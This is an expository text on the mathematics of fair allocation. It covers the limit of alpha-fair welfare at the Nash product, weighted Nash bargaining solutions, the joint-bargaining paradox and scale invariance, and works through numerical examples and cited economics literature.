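| Alpha | 5^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha) | After subtracting 1/(1 − alpha) |
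|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.746 | 1.746 |
| 0.99 | 101.622 | 1.622 |
| 0.999 | 1,001.611 | 1.611 |
| 1.001 | −998.392 | 1.608 |
| 1.01 | −98.403 | 1.597 |
| 1.1 | −8.513 | 1.487 |

The part that diverges, 1/(1 − alpha), does not depend on u. With n parties, removing it from each term subtracts n/(1 − alpha) from every outcome's score, so the ranking stays the same. If some outcomes had more parties than others, the subtraction could change the ranking. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* builds the subtraction into its definition of the family.

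To find what remains, let s = 1 − alpha. Since u = e^(log u), the series for the exponential function gives

u^s = e^(s log u) = 1 + s log u + s²(log u)²/2 + …

Subtracting 1 and dividing by s gives

(u^s − 1)/s = log u + (s/2)(log u)² + …

As s goes to zero, every term on the right except the first vanishes. The sum over all parties therefore approaches the sum of the logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product.

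Near the limit, the second term breaks ties in the Nash product. Summed over the parties, it is (1 − alpha)/2 times the sum of the squared logarithms of their utilities. For example, utilities of 5 and 5 have the same product as utilities of 1 and 25, but their squared logarithms sum to 5.2 rather than 10.4. The second term is positive when alpha is slightly below one, which favors the unequal pair, and negative when alpha is slightly above one, which favors the equal pair. In general, among outcomes with the same product, the sum of the squared logarithms is smallest when the utilities are equal.

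### The geometric mean

The equally distributed equivalent needs no subtraction, because the outer root cancels the part that would diverge. Taking its logarithm and expanding in the same way gives

log(equivalent) = mean of the logarithms + (1 − alpha)/2 × variance of the logarithms + …

When alpha is one, only the mean of the logarithms remains, so the equivalent income is the geometric mean. For incomes of 10 and 40, this is the square root of 400, or 20. The logarithms of these incomes have a variance of 0.48, and the first two terms give estimates of 22.6 when alpha is 0.5 and 15.7 when alpha is 2. The exact values are 22.5 and 16, so the approximation is useful even when alpha is well away from one.

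If incomes are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, Creedy shows that the index is exactly 1 − e^(−alpha × variance/2), where the variance is that of the logarithms. With a variance of 0.4, the index is 18% when alpha is one and 33% when it is two. Of two lognormal distributions, the one with the larger variance is therefore more unequal whatever the value of alpha. The lognormal curve fits many countries' incomes reasonably well, but Creedy notes that benefit rules and tax thresholds can create spikes in the actual distribution. New Zealand's public pension produces a large spike near the bottom. When distributions depart from the lognormal curve in this way, changing alpha can reverse which one is more unequal.

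### Convergence of the chosen outcomes

To conclude from the scores that the alpha-fair outcome approaches the Nash outcome, we also need to know that a small change in the scores moves the best outcome only slightly. This is true if the feasible set is convex and compact and contains at least one outcome in which every party has positive utility.

We can choose a common unit so that nobody's utility exceeds 1. This changes no ranking within the family and makes every logarithm zero or negative. Take any outcome that gives everyone a positive utility, and call the sum of its logarithms −K. Consider the outcomes in which some party gets less than an amount delta. After the subtraction, their scores are at most (delta^s − 1)/s, which approaches log(delta) as alpha approaches one. If delta is small enough that log(delta) is below −K − 1, all of these outcomes score lower than the first one once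 alpha is sufficiently close to one. The highest-scoring outcome must then give every party at least delta.

For the outcomes that remain, every logarithm lies between log(delta) and zero, so the gap between the alpha-fair score and the sum of logarithms is at most about n|1 − alpha|(log delta)²/2 for every one of them. The outcome with the largest product is unique because the set is convex. Any outcome more than a given distance from it has a sum of logarithms lower by at least some fixed amount. Once alpha is so close to one that the gap is less than half this amount, no outcome that far away can have the highest alpha-fair score. The distance was arbitrary, so the alpha-fair outcomes converge to the one with the largest product.

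The proof uses convexity only to rule out ties. If the only choices are (5, 5) and (1, 25), and lotteries are not allowed, the rule picks (1, 25) for every alpha just below one and (5, 5) for every alpha just above. Both choices have the largest product, 25, but the limits from the two sides differ.

### Parties who get nothing

The proof also assumed that all parties can have positive utility at once. In a convex set, this fails only if some party gets nothing under every outcome. If each party gains under at least one outcome, a lottery over those outcomes gives all of them positive expected utility. A party who can never gain has no effect on the choice when alpha is below one, and we can leave them out of the product.

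Cases are harder when the parties cannot use lotteries and someone must receive nothing. Suppose a fund can help at most two of three applicants, and the possible utilities are (100, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (1, 5, 0). The scores below use the original form of the family, in which a utility of zero contributes nothing when alpha is below one.

| Alpha | 100, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
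| 0.5 | 20.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 15.8 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| 0.99 | 104.7 | 201.4 | 201.6 |

When k parties are above zero, the score is k/(1 − alpha) plus the sum of their logarithms, plus terms that vanish as alpha approaches one from below. The first term grows without bound, so outcomes with more parties above zero eventually rank higher, whatever the sizes of the utilities. Outcomes with the same number of parties above zero are ranked by the product of their positive utilities. In the example, the switch from (100, 0, 0) to (1, 5, 0) happens at an alpha of about 0.81. This order of priorities is debatable, since with alpha close enough to one, (0.001, 0.001, 0) would also rank above (100, 0, 0).

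The limit from above one does not rank the three outcomes. It involves dividing by a power of zero, which makes all three scores minus infinity, and the logarithm at one does the same. Anyone who wants to apply the product in such cases must add a rule. The limit from below supplies the rule of first counting the parties above zero.

### Bill and Jack's trade under other values of alpha

Nash's barter example shows how much the choice of alpha matters when everyone can gain. Using any alpha other than one requires assuming that a unit of utility means the same for Bill as for Jack.

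On the efficient frontier, Bill loses 2 units for each unit Jack gains from the ball, and 3 for each unit Jack gains from the knife. At Nash's solution, where Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, the exchange rate is (12/5)^alpha. If this rate is below 2, Jack's gain does not justify giving him the ball for certain. If it is above 3, Jack should also have some chance of keeping the knife. The rule selects Nash's solution when the rate is between 2 and 3, which means alpha is between about 0.79 and 1.25, since 2.4^0.79 is about 2 and 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

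| Alpha | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | What happens to the ball and the knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to about 0.55 | 14 | 4 | Bill gets both |
| 0.7 | 12.62 | 4.69 | Jack has a 69% chance of the ball |
| about 0.79 to 1.25 | 12 | 5 | Jack gets the ball, Bill the knife |
| 2 | 9.88 | 5.71 | Jack gets the ball and a 35% chance of the knife |
| 10 | 7.32 | 6.56 | Jack gets the ball and a 78% chance of the knife |
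| without bound | 6.75 | 6.75 | Jack gets the ball and an 88% chance of the knife |

When alpha is zero, all the outcomes between (18, 0) and (14, 4) tie, because each has a total of 18. Any positive alpha breaks the tie in Jack's favor.

Nash's solution is the chosen outcome for a range of alpha values because it is at a corner of the frontier, where the rate at which Bill and Jack can trade utility jumps from 2 to 3. Without corners, the outcome would generally shift with every change in alpha. On the straight stretch beyond the corner, for instance, Bill's gain is 3^(1/alpha) times Jack's, and this ratio falls toward one as alpha grows.

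There is a way to check such results without solving the whole problem. Marašević, Stein and Zussman (2015), in *A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems*, take from Mo and Walrand's network paper the condition that u* is alpha-fair if no other feasible u makes the sum of

(u_i − u_i*) / (u_i*)^alpha

positive. Each part of the sum is a party's change in utility times the slope of its term at u*. Because the welfare function is concave, a move that does not raise welfare at these slopes cannot raise it at all. At alpha equal to one, the parts are percentage changes. Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, derive the same test for that case, and use the family to balance the progress of a machine-learning model on several tasks.

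When alpha is one, Nash's trade, (12, 5), passes the test. Moving to (14, 4) raises Bill's gain by 17% but lowers Jack's by 20%, and moving to (6, 7) lowers Bill's by 50% but raises Jack's by only 40%. When alpha is two, Nash's trade fails the test because the move to (6, 7) gives −6/144 + 2/25, or about +0.04.

### Bounds for packing problems

Convergence alone does not establish how close to one alpha has to be. Marašević and colleagues studied this for packing problems, in which each constraint, such as the capacity of a network link, limits a weighted total of the parties' shares and no weight is negative. They designed an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal allocation for alpha equal to one, with an error e that the user sets. They then proved that the same allocation's score is within a fraction 2e of the best possible score for every alpha in a narrow range around one. The width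 of this range is proportional to e² divided by the square of a logarithm that grows with the size of the problem.

This guarantee is weak. For an error setting of 0.1, the range extends at most 0.0005 to either side of one. More importantly, the score includes the large constant 1/(1 − alpha), so very different allocations can have nearly the same score. Suppose two connections share a link of capacity 1, and alpha is 0.9995. An equal split scores 3,998.6, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 3,997.6. The second split is within 0.03% of the best score, although one connection gets a fifth of what it would get under the best allocation. The theorem is useful for computing scores, but it does not limit how far any party's share can move. The argument from the corner of the frontier gives much more information about Bill and Jack.

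Their result for large alpha does apply to each party's share. It states that every share is within a fraction e of its max-min value once alpha reaches

log(R × n × A) / e,

where n is the number of parties, R is the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight on the parties' terms, and A is the largest coefficient in the constraints after rescaling the smallest to 1. Bill and Jack's frontier fits this framework if we also count every pair of gains below it as feasible. Here R is 1, n is 2 and A is 4, so an alpha of 20.8 guarantees that both gains are within 10% of 6.75. The actual gains at that alpha are 7.02 and 6.66, which are within about 4%, and an alpha of 8.5 would have been enough for 10%.

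### Unequal utility and the diminishing utility of income

Two people may both want to maximize the product of incomes, but for different reasons. One may think that a person's utility is the logarithm of income and that society should maximize total utility, which implies an inequality aversion (alpha) of zero with respect to utility. The other may treat income itself as utility and choose an alpha of one. Their formulas are identical, so a preference for equal incomes is consistent with either view.

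Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, separates the two parts in cost-benefit analysis, where analysts can give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. If the aim is to maximize total utility, the weight on a person's extra dollar is the utility it adds for them. If the aim is also to give priority to people who are worse off, the weight is that utility multiplied by a second factor, which falls as the person's utility rises. Alpha in the alpha-fair family determines only the second factor.

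Economists have tried to estimate the first part from data. They report it as an elasticity, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of money falls when a person's income or consumption rises by 1%. Governments use it in long-term planning because it affects how much less an extra pound is worth to a richer future generation. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) combines evidence from income taxes, saving, consumer demand and insurance, and gives a central estimate of 1.5. The confidence interval excludes 1, the value in official British guidance at the time.

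HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites this estimate and Layard and colleagues' 2008 estimate of 1.3, but keeps the elasticity at 1.0. If one person has twice another's income, an extra pound is worth 50% as much to the richer person with an elasticity of 1.0, 41% as much with 1.3 and 35% as much with 1.5. After stakeholders raised concerns about its approach to discounting, HM Treasury (2025) commissioned an independent review and published the review's conclusions in June 2026.

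Hammitt doubts that people's choices can reveal this elasticity. Suppose that someone is indifferent between an income of 20 for certain and a coin toss between 10 and 40. This fits a logarithmic utility function, since 20 is the geometric mean of 10 and 40. The same choice would also fit a person whose well-being rises in proportion to income but who dislikes risk for its own sake. Hammitt makes a parallel argument about saving, where a person may simply prefer steady consumption. Happiness surveys avoid this problem but require assuming that each step on the answer scale represents the same amount of well-being for everyone. Tax rates may reflect the government's priority for the poor as well as the utility of income.

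Matthew Adler and John Broome, whom Hammitt cites, avoid the difficulty by assuming that people are neutral toward risk in well-being itself, so that choices between gambles do measure well-being. The position is coherent, but no observed choice can confirm the assumption, so Hammitt seems right that the weights require a judgment. Agreement between different methods, such as those Groom and Maddison combined, makes an estimate a more reliable description of behavior, but it does not show whether the behavior measures well-being.

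Anyone who accepts an elasticity can still add an aversion to unequal utility, alpha. If the elasticity is below one and utility is zero at zero income, the result is another member of Atkinson's family, whose aversion to unequal incomes is the elasticity plus alpha times (1 − elasticity). For example, an elasticity of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.5 give 0.75. When alpha is one, the aversion to unequal incomes is one whatever the elasticity, and maximizing the product of utilities is the same as maximizing the product of incomes.

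The published estimates are above one, however, and this simple result fails at one or above. Utility then falls without limit as income approaches zero, so someone has to choose the income at which utility is zero. With logarithmic utility and incomes of 10 and 40, as before, an extra unit of income adds 4 times as much utility for the poorer person. If utility is zero at an income of 5, the richer person's utility is 3 times the poorer's, and the Nash product gives the poorer person's extra unit 12 times as much weight as the richer's. If utility is zero at an income of 1, the ratio of utilities is only 1.6, and the poorer person's extra unit gets 6.4 times as much weight.

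## Weights in the Nash product, 1972 to 1977

Nash's symmetry condition gives two bargainers equal gains whenever the feasible set does not distinguish between them. Bargainers can still differ in other ways. One may be a better negotiator, for example, or may speak for more people. Without symmetry, Nash's other conditions lead to a weighted Nash product, in which each party's gain has its own exponent:

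(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂.

The exponents w₁ and w₂ are the parties' weights. Doubling both weights squares every outcome's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only their ratio matters. Economists usually scale the weights to add up to one.

### One choice determines the rest

Exponents first appeared in a theory of bargainers who are unsure of each other's preferences. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, modeled the negotiation as a game, looked for its stable equilibria, and used axioms to select one outcome. That outcome maximizes a product in which each possible type of bargainer has a separate factor, raised to the probability of that type. If Jack is keen to trade with probability 0.75 and reluctant with probability 0.25, the keen Jack's gain is raised to the power 0.75 and the reluctant Jack's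 gain to the power 0.25.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, returned to Nash's setting, where the bargainers know each other's preferences, and described every rule that satisfies all of Nash's conditions except symmetry. Suppose two parties can share 3 units of utility in any way, and such a rule gives the first party 2 and the second party 1. That division determines the rule's outcome in every other problem, including Bill and Jack's barter.

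Dividing Bill's gains by 7 and Jack's by 4 moves the trade that gives them 14 and 4 to (2, 1). The gains at the other corners of their frontier then sum to less than 3, so all the trades that both would accept are also ways of sharing at most 3 units. The rule chose (2, 1) from that larger set, so by independence it must choose (2, 1) again, which means gains of 14 and 4 in the original units. This trade has the largest product when Bill's gain is squared, since 14² × 4 = 784, compared with 12² × 5 = 720 for Nash's trade.

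The argument works for any convex feasible set. If we rescale the utilities so that the point with the largest u₁²u₂ moves to (2, 1), no feasible point has a sum above 3, for the same reason that none has a sum above 2 in Nash's proof.

Independence thus requires a party to have the same weight in every problem. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes this axiom to allow more flexible rules, and shows that the resulting rules still use weighted products but compute a separate set of weights for each outcome. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, also dropped symmetry, but let the result depend on both the status quo and a separate threat point. They obtained a class of solutions with no simple formula.

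### A weight of two as two people

Kalai also proved that the weighted solutions are exactly those obtained from the equal-weight solution by replicating the players. Suppose three housemates share a television and must choose the fraction x of evenings on which they watch films instead of football. Two prefer films and each have utility x. The third prefers football and has utility 1 − x. If they cannot agree, the television stays off and everyone has utility 0.

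With equal weights, the three-person Nash product is x × x × (1 − x), or x²(1 − x). It is largest when x, the share of evenings given to films, is two thirds. A negotiation between one film fan with a weight of 2 and one football fan with a weight of 1 gives the same product and result. Weights of 3 and 2 correspond to three copies of one party and two of the other, and ratios of whole numbers can approximate any other ratio as closely as needed.

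Replication makes unequal weights compatible with treating people equally, because the film fans' larger weight comes from counting each housemate once. Replication does not explain why a single person who represents no one else should have a weight of 2.

### Dividing a fixed sum

When two parties divide a sum of money and their utilities are the amounts they receive, the weights have a simple effect. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gains over the disagreement point. The logarithm of the weighted product is w₁ log g₁ + w₂ log g₂. A small extra unit adds w₁/g₁ to it if the first party receives the unit, and w₂/g₂ if the second does. At the best division these must be equal, since otherwise moving money from one party to the other would increase the total. The gains are therefore proportional to the weights. If the weights sum to one, each party receives

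d_i + w_i × (total − d₁ − d₂).

The expression in parentheses is the surplus, the amount the parties can create only by agreeing. With 100 to divide and disagreement payoffs of 20 and 0, the surplus is 80. Equal weights give the parties 60 and 40, while weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give them 73.3 and 26.7. The formula also works for more than two parties if all their disagreement payoffs are subtracted from the total.

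The larger a party's weight, the less its final payoff depends on its disagreement payoff. If the first party's disagreement payoff rises by 3, its final payoff rises by 1.5 with a weight of 1/2, but by only 1 with a weight of 2/3. The rise also shrinks the surplus, and a party that receives more of the surplus loses more when it shrinks.

In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Anbarci and Sun (2012) describe the weighted product as the standard tool in economic models of job search, where a firm and a worker must agree on a wage. If the firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, its weight is one, and the worker gets only the value of remaining unemployed.

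When utilities do not trade at a constant rate, the gains are not generally proportional to the weights. Matveenko shows in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining* that wherever the frontier is smooth, its elasticity at the solution still equals the ratio of the weights. If the first party has twice the second's weight, a 1% increase in the first party's gain reduces the second party's gain by 2%.

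Matveenko also gives a geometric version. The line that touches the frontier at the solution meets each axis at one point, and the solution is the average of these two points, weighted by the parties' weights. With equal weights, the solution is their midpoint.

This guarantees each party a minimum share of its largest possible gain. The feasible set lies on or below the line, so no party can gain more than the amount at which the line meets its axis. A party with a weight of 2/3 therefore always gets at least two thirds of its largest possible gain. Equivalently, it does at least as well as it would with a two-thirds chance of dictating the agreement. Anbarci and Sun prove that this guarantee and independence together characterize the weighted Nash solution for a particular weight, whereas the older axioms identify the family of rules without determining which weights to use.

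### Raising one party's weight

A party never loses from an increase in its own weight. To prove this, let r be the first party's weight divided by the second's, and let A and B be the logarithms of their gains at the best outcome. Then raise the ratio to r′, and let A′ and B′ be the logarithms at the new best outcome. Each outcome is at least as good as the other under the weights that select it, so

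rA + B ≥ rA′ + B′ and

r′A′ + B′ ≥ r′A + B.

Adding the two inequalities and canceling B and B′ gives

(r′ − r)(A′ − A) ≥ 0.

Since r′ is larger than r, A′ cannot be smaller than A. The first inequality then implies that B′ cannot be larger than B, so the second party never benefits.

The proof does not require a convex feasible set, so it also holds when the parties cannot use lotteries. With three or more parties, B becomes the weighted sum of the other parties' logarithms. The party whose weight rises still cannot end up worse off, although one of the others may gain.

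### Bill and Jack with unequal weights

Nash's barter example shows that a party may also gain nothing from a larger weight. The table gives the solution for different ratios of Bill's weight to Jack's.

| Bill's weight divided by Jack's | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | What happens to the ball and the knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 to 3.5 | 14 | 4 | Bill gets both |
| 1.5 | 13.2 | 4.4 | Jack has a 40% chance of the ball |
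| 0.8 to 1.2 | 12 | 5 | Jack gets the ball, Bill the knife |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | Jack gets the ball and a 50% chance of the knife |
| 0.21 to 0.29 | 6 | 7 | Jack gets both |

With equal weights, a small gain in Jack's utility at Nash's trade counts 2.4 times as much as an equal gain in Bill's. If Bill's weight is r times Jack's, it counts 2.4/r times as much. Bill loses 2 units of utility for each unit Jack gains from the ball, and would lose 3 for each unit Jack gained from keeping the knife. The solution therefore stays the same as long as 2.4/r is between 2 and 3, which means r is between 0.8 and 1.2.

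Small changes in the weights therefore leave the solution at the corner, just as small changes in alpha do. Once the ratio of the weights leaves the range, the solution moves along a straight part of the frontier until it reaches the next corner. If lotteries were impossible, the solution would jump from (12, 5) to (14, 4) when the ratio reached about 1.45.

If Bill and Jack can pay each other, the boundary of their possible gains has no corners. They make the trade with the largest total gain whatever their weights are, and the weights affect only the payment. Bill pays Jack 5 if their weights are equal, and 2 if Bill's weight is twice Jack's.

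### Weights and curved utilities

A weight can have exactly the same effect as a curved utility function. Let two parties divide one unit of money, with nothing for either if they disagree. The first party's utility from a share x is x^a, and the second party's is 1 − x. With equal weights, the logarithm of the Nash product is

a log x + log(1 − x).

It is largest when a/x = 1/(1 − x), so the first party's share is

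x = a/(1 + a).

But a log x + log(1 − x) is also the score for two parties with linear utilities and weights a and 1, so we cannot tell from the division of the money whether a party is risk-averse or has a small weight.

In Kıbrıs's example of a tariff negotiation, a candidate for membership in the European Union has the same weight as the Union and gets a tariff of one third when its utility is the square root of the tariff. A risk-neutral candidate with half the Union's weight would get the same tariff, so an observer who saw only the tariff couldn't tell the two cases apart. A candidate with square-root utility and twice the Union's weight would get a tariff of one half, as would a risk-neutral candidate with the same weight as the Union. If the two parties have weights w₁ and w₂ and their utilities are powers with exponents a and b, only the ratio of w₁a to w₂b affects the division.

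Other evidence can sometimes separate the two explanations. A person with square-root utility would exchange a coin toss between 0 and 100 for a certain 25, while a risk-neutral person would want 50. Comparing negotiations with different fallbacks can also help. Suppose two parties divide 100 and the first gets a third when neither has a fallback. If the first party then acquires a fallback of 20, it should get 55.6 under the risk-averse explanation and 46.7 under the small-weight explanation. This test depends on knowing the form of the utility function and on the parties actually following Nash's solution.

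Mistakes about a party's fallback also distort estimates of bargaining power. When a sum of 100 is divided 60 to 40 and the second party's fallback is 0, the first party's estimated weight is 0.6 if its own fallback is 0, 0.5 if it is 20, and 0.33 if it is 40. If the frontier has corners, a range of weights may fit the outcome even when the utilities and fallbacks are known exactly. Nash's trade between Bill and Jack, for example, is consistent with any weight ratio from 0.8 to 1.2.

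An estimated weight is therefore best understood as a summary of whatever the rest of the model leaves out. Many job-search models give firms and workers unequal weights. Anbarci and Sun note that differences in patience could justify this, but that these models usually assume everyone is equally patient. Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, complains more broadly that supply-chain analysts introduced weights to represent power without understanding well what the weights imply.

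### The joint-bargaining paradox

Three people who divide a sum of money with equal weights get a third each. If two of them merge and negotiate as one party, each party gets half, so the pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and each member's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Harsanyi described this result in 1977. Economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox because people usually form unions and alliances to get more.

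The loss can be much larger. If c of n people merge and the rest remain separate, the group's share falls from c/n to 1/(n − c + 1). If 99 of 100 people merge, their share falls from 99% to 50%. Splitting up has the opposite effect. A firm that sent two subsidiaries, each with a full weight, to negotiate with one supplier would raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3.

In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues propose a solution for groups that has this property whenever nobody can achieve anything without everyone's agreement. In *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) show that it is a weighted Nash solution. Each person's weight is one divided by the product of the number of groups and the size of that person's group, so the two members of the pair each have weight 1/4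 and the third person has weight 1/2.

One of Chae and Heidhues's axioms explains the result. Under this axiom, if all members of a group are alike, the group may send one member to negotiate for them, and that member should get the same payoff as before. This gives the delegate the weight of one person, whereas a delegate for two people has a weight of 2 in Kalai's replication argument.

Giving each group a weight equal to its headcount removes the paradox. The merged pair then has a weight of 2 against 1 and receives 2/3 of the money, as its members did when they negotiated separately. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) characterizes a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its headcount raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent of 0 gives all groups equal weight, and an exponent of 1 weights them by headcount. With exponents of 0, 0.5, 1 and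 2, the merged pair receives 50%, 59%, 67% and 80% of the money, respectively. Only an exponent of 1 leaves the pair with neither a gain nor a loss from merging.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, builds group size into the bargaining procedure. Each group first agrees on a proposal, then a lottery selects one group's proposal for the others to accept or reject. If every group has the same chance of being selected, people who merge give up some of their chances to make proposals. Vidal-Puga instead makes each group's chance proportional to its size.

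In his numerical example, some pairs can also produce something without the third person. Two people expect 1.135 each if they stay separate. If they merge, they expect 1.125 each when all groups have equal chances to propose, and 1.167 each when the chances depend on group size. The later version, Vidal-Puga (2012), proves that the paradox disappears in all convex games, where a person adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

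The paradox also depends on what merging involves. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* reports earlier work with Watanabe in which coalition members could agree to share their payoffs but still negotiate individually. When utilities were linear in money, forming a coalition did not change the division.

Imai then considers one person with a linear utility and two with square-root utilities. With equal weights, they get shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as if all three had linear utilities and the second and third had half the first person's weight. If those two merge into one party with a square-root utility, their total share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Giving the merged party a weight of 2 would restore it to 1/2.

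A contract between the pair's members can also change how hard they bargain. In Imai's example, one member receives an amount proportional to the square of the pair's total. The square cancels the square root in this member's utility, so the utility rises in proportion to the total and the member bargains like a risk-neutral person. Because the other party must satisfy this tougher negotiator, the pair's total rises to 2/3. Whether both members benefit depends on how the contract divides that total.

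Mergers can also matter outside these simple divisions. *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions* (Upmann and Müller, 2013) models a firm whose two types of workers can form one union or two. Under the weighted Nash solution, at least one type benefits from resisting a joint union.

### What could justify a weight

Headcount is the clearest justification for the weights when the parties are groups of people with similar interests. It gives every person the same weight and removes the incentive for groups to merge or split merely to change the weights. But someone still has to decide who counts as a member. Suppose two people divide one unit equally, and a third person, whose participation adds nothing, joins one of them. Headcount weights raise that side's share from 1/2 to 2/3. Vidal-Puga defends this by arguing that someone with nothing to contribute can still have bargaining power.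 But using headcount as a standard of fairness gives both sides a reason to recruit people who have no stake in the outcome.

A group's size also does not reliably predict what it gets. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed surplus, with each group voting on whether to ratify the agreement. A group's total is independent of its size but rises with the majority it requires for ratification, presumably because the other side has to satisfy more of the group's members. A small group that needs near unanimity could therefore do better than a large group that needs a bare majority.

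Weights that represent power are better suited to predicting an agreement than to judging it. Kıbrıs interprets the exponents as bargaining power, but that term covers several advantages that can enter the model in other ways. A party's own fallback belongs in the disagreement point. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) show that what a group could get by leaving should limit which agreements are acceptable, rather than being subtracted from anyone's payoff. Under their axioms, the solution still maximizes a weighted Nash product, with equal weights only if we add symmetry.

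Suppose three parties with equal weights and disagreement payoffs of zero divide 90. Each gets 30. If the first two could leave and share 50, the division would not change, because they already get 60 together. If they could leave and share 70, they would get 35 each and the third party would get 20. If instead the first party alone had a disagreement payoff of 15, the division would be 40, 25 and 25. Raising a party's weight because it has good alternatives would count the same advantage twice if the model already includes those alternatives.

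Power can also affect what people consider fair. In Matveenko's model, a community multiplies each party's gain by a coefficient and prefers the agreement whose smallest result is largest. Before the bargaining, the parties use the media and political connections to influence which coefficients the community will accept. The outcome maximizes the weighted Nash product, with the parties' powers as exponents. If two parties divide 90 and one is twice as powerful as the other, the stronger party gets 60. The community sees this division as equal because it counts the stronger party's gains half as much as the other's. Public acceptance of a set of weights is therefore weak evidence that they are just.

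Entitlement is another justification for weights. Matveenko quotes the economist Ken Binmore on psychologists who find that people consider an outcome fair when gains are proportional to each person's "social index", or standing. Using the index as a weight makes gains proportional to it when a fixed sum of money is divided, but not in general. With a weight ratio of 2 to 1, Bill gains 3.5 times as much as Jack, whereas gains in a ratio of 2 to 1 would be 10.8 for Bill and 5.4 for Jack. Someone who thinks Bill is entitled to twice Jack's gain needs a common unit of utility and a rule that equalizes weighted gains. A weight of 2/3 in the Nash product instead gives Bill a claim to at least two thirds of the most he could gain.

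Contributions are easiest to use as weights when they are amounts of money. Suppose two partners invest 60 and 40 in a venture that will return 150 if they cooperate. If each can withdraw their investment, the disagreement payoffs are 60 and 40, and equal weights give the partners 85 and 65. If the money is already spent and neither has a fallback, equal weights give them 75 each. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give them 90 and 60 in both cases, so each partner's return is proportional to their investment.

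The parties' contributions to the surplus are harder to separate. When neither party can produce any of it alone, each one's participation adds the whole surplus, which gives no reason for unequal weights. The partners can point to their investments only because they made them before the bargaining began, and they still have to agree to count money but not, for example, the idea for the venture.

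## The product as a social welfare function, 1979 to 1980

A party can also acquire a weight by accident, through the unit in which someone records its utility. If we multiply party i's utility by c, its term in the alpha-fair sum becomes

(c × u_i)^(1 − alpha) / (1 − alpha) = c^(1 − alpha) × u_i^(1 − alpha) / (1 − alpha).

The factor c^(1 − alpha) acts as a weight on that party's term. When alpha is one, the term becomes log c + log u_i. The constant log c shifts every outcome's score by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. For any alpha, multiplying everybody's utility by the same c doesn't change the choice, because every term then has the same weight.

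In Nash's barter example, suppose we multiply all of Jack's utilities by ten and leave Bill's unchanged. The table gives the chosen gains for Bill and Jack, converted back to the original units.

| Alpha | Original numbers | Jack's numbers multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything from (18, 0) to (14, 4) | (0, 8.5) |
| 0.5 | (14, 4) | (6.23, 6.92) |
| 1 | (12, 5) | (12, 5) |
| 2 | (9.88, 5.71) | (14, 4) |
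| without bound | (6.75, 6.75) | (16.36, 1.64) |

The larger numbers make each object look more valuable in Jack's hands, but they also make him look better off. When alpha is below one, the rule is closer to adding up utilities, so the first effect is stronger and Jack gains. When alpha is above one, the rule favors the worse off more strongly, so the second effect is stronger and he loses. The two effects cancel when alpha equals one.

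### Changes of unit and changes in well-being

Osborne (1978) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons* that a relation between measurements is meaningful only if it holds under every arbitrary choice of scale. The number for one steel rod's length may exceed the number for another's weight, but a different unit of length can reverse the order, so the comparison is meaningless. Osborne thought that comparisons between people's utilities were usually meaningless for the same reason. When we give a spare ballet ticket to Jones because "he would enjoy it more than Smith", we only need to know how highly each man ranks the ballet among other possible gifts.

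The product relies on comparisons within each person's own preferences. These comparisons are ratios of one person's utilities, as in Zeuthen's theory of concessions, so the units cancel.

Chen and Hooker object that scale invariance, which allows each party's scale to change separately, rules out the comparisons that fairness requires. If Jack's numbers rise tenfold because he falls ill and the objects now relieve severe pain, the Nash solution stays at (12, 5), as if only the unit had changed. Nebel (2024) distinguishes real changes in well-being from changes of unit, and only a change of unit is a good reason to ignore the new numbers. Scale invariance is therefore most convincing when nobody knows how the parties' units compare, and it is a poor principle for a hospital that knows one patient will benefit far more than another.

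### Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem

Nash's axioms select one point from a feasible set. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura instead asked how society should rank all outcomes without comparing units of utility between people.

An earlier result in Osborne (1976), *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, was an obstacle. It concerns social rankings based on utilities whose zero and unit are both arbitrary for each person. If the ranking of two states may depend only on people's utilities in those two states, an impossibility theorem like Kenneth Arrow's follows. Arrow had proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's preference orderings into a social ordering satisfies a set of reasonable conditions. Utilities in two states give no more information than a preference ordering here, because a new zero and unit can turn a person's utilities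 of 3 and 5 into 0 and 100, or into any other two numbers in the same order. Osborne found that a social ranking becomes possible if it may also use utilities in other states, but even the smallest such relaxation adds as many states as there are people.

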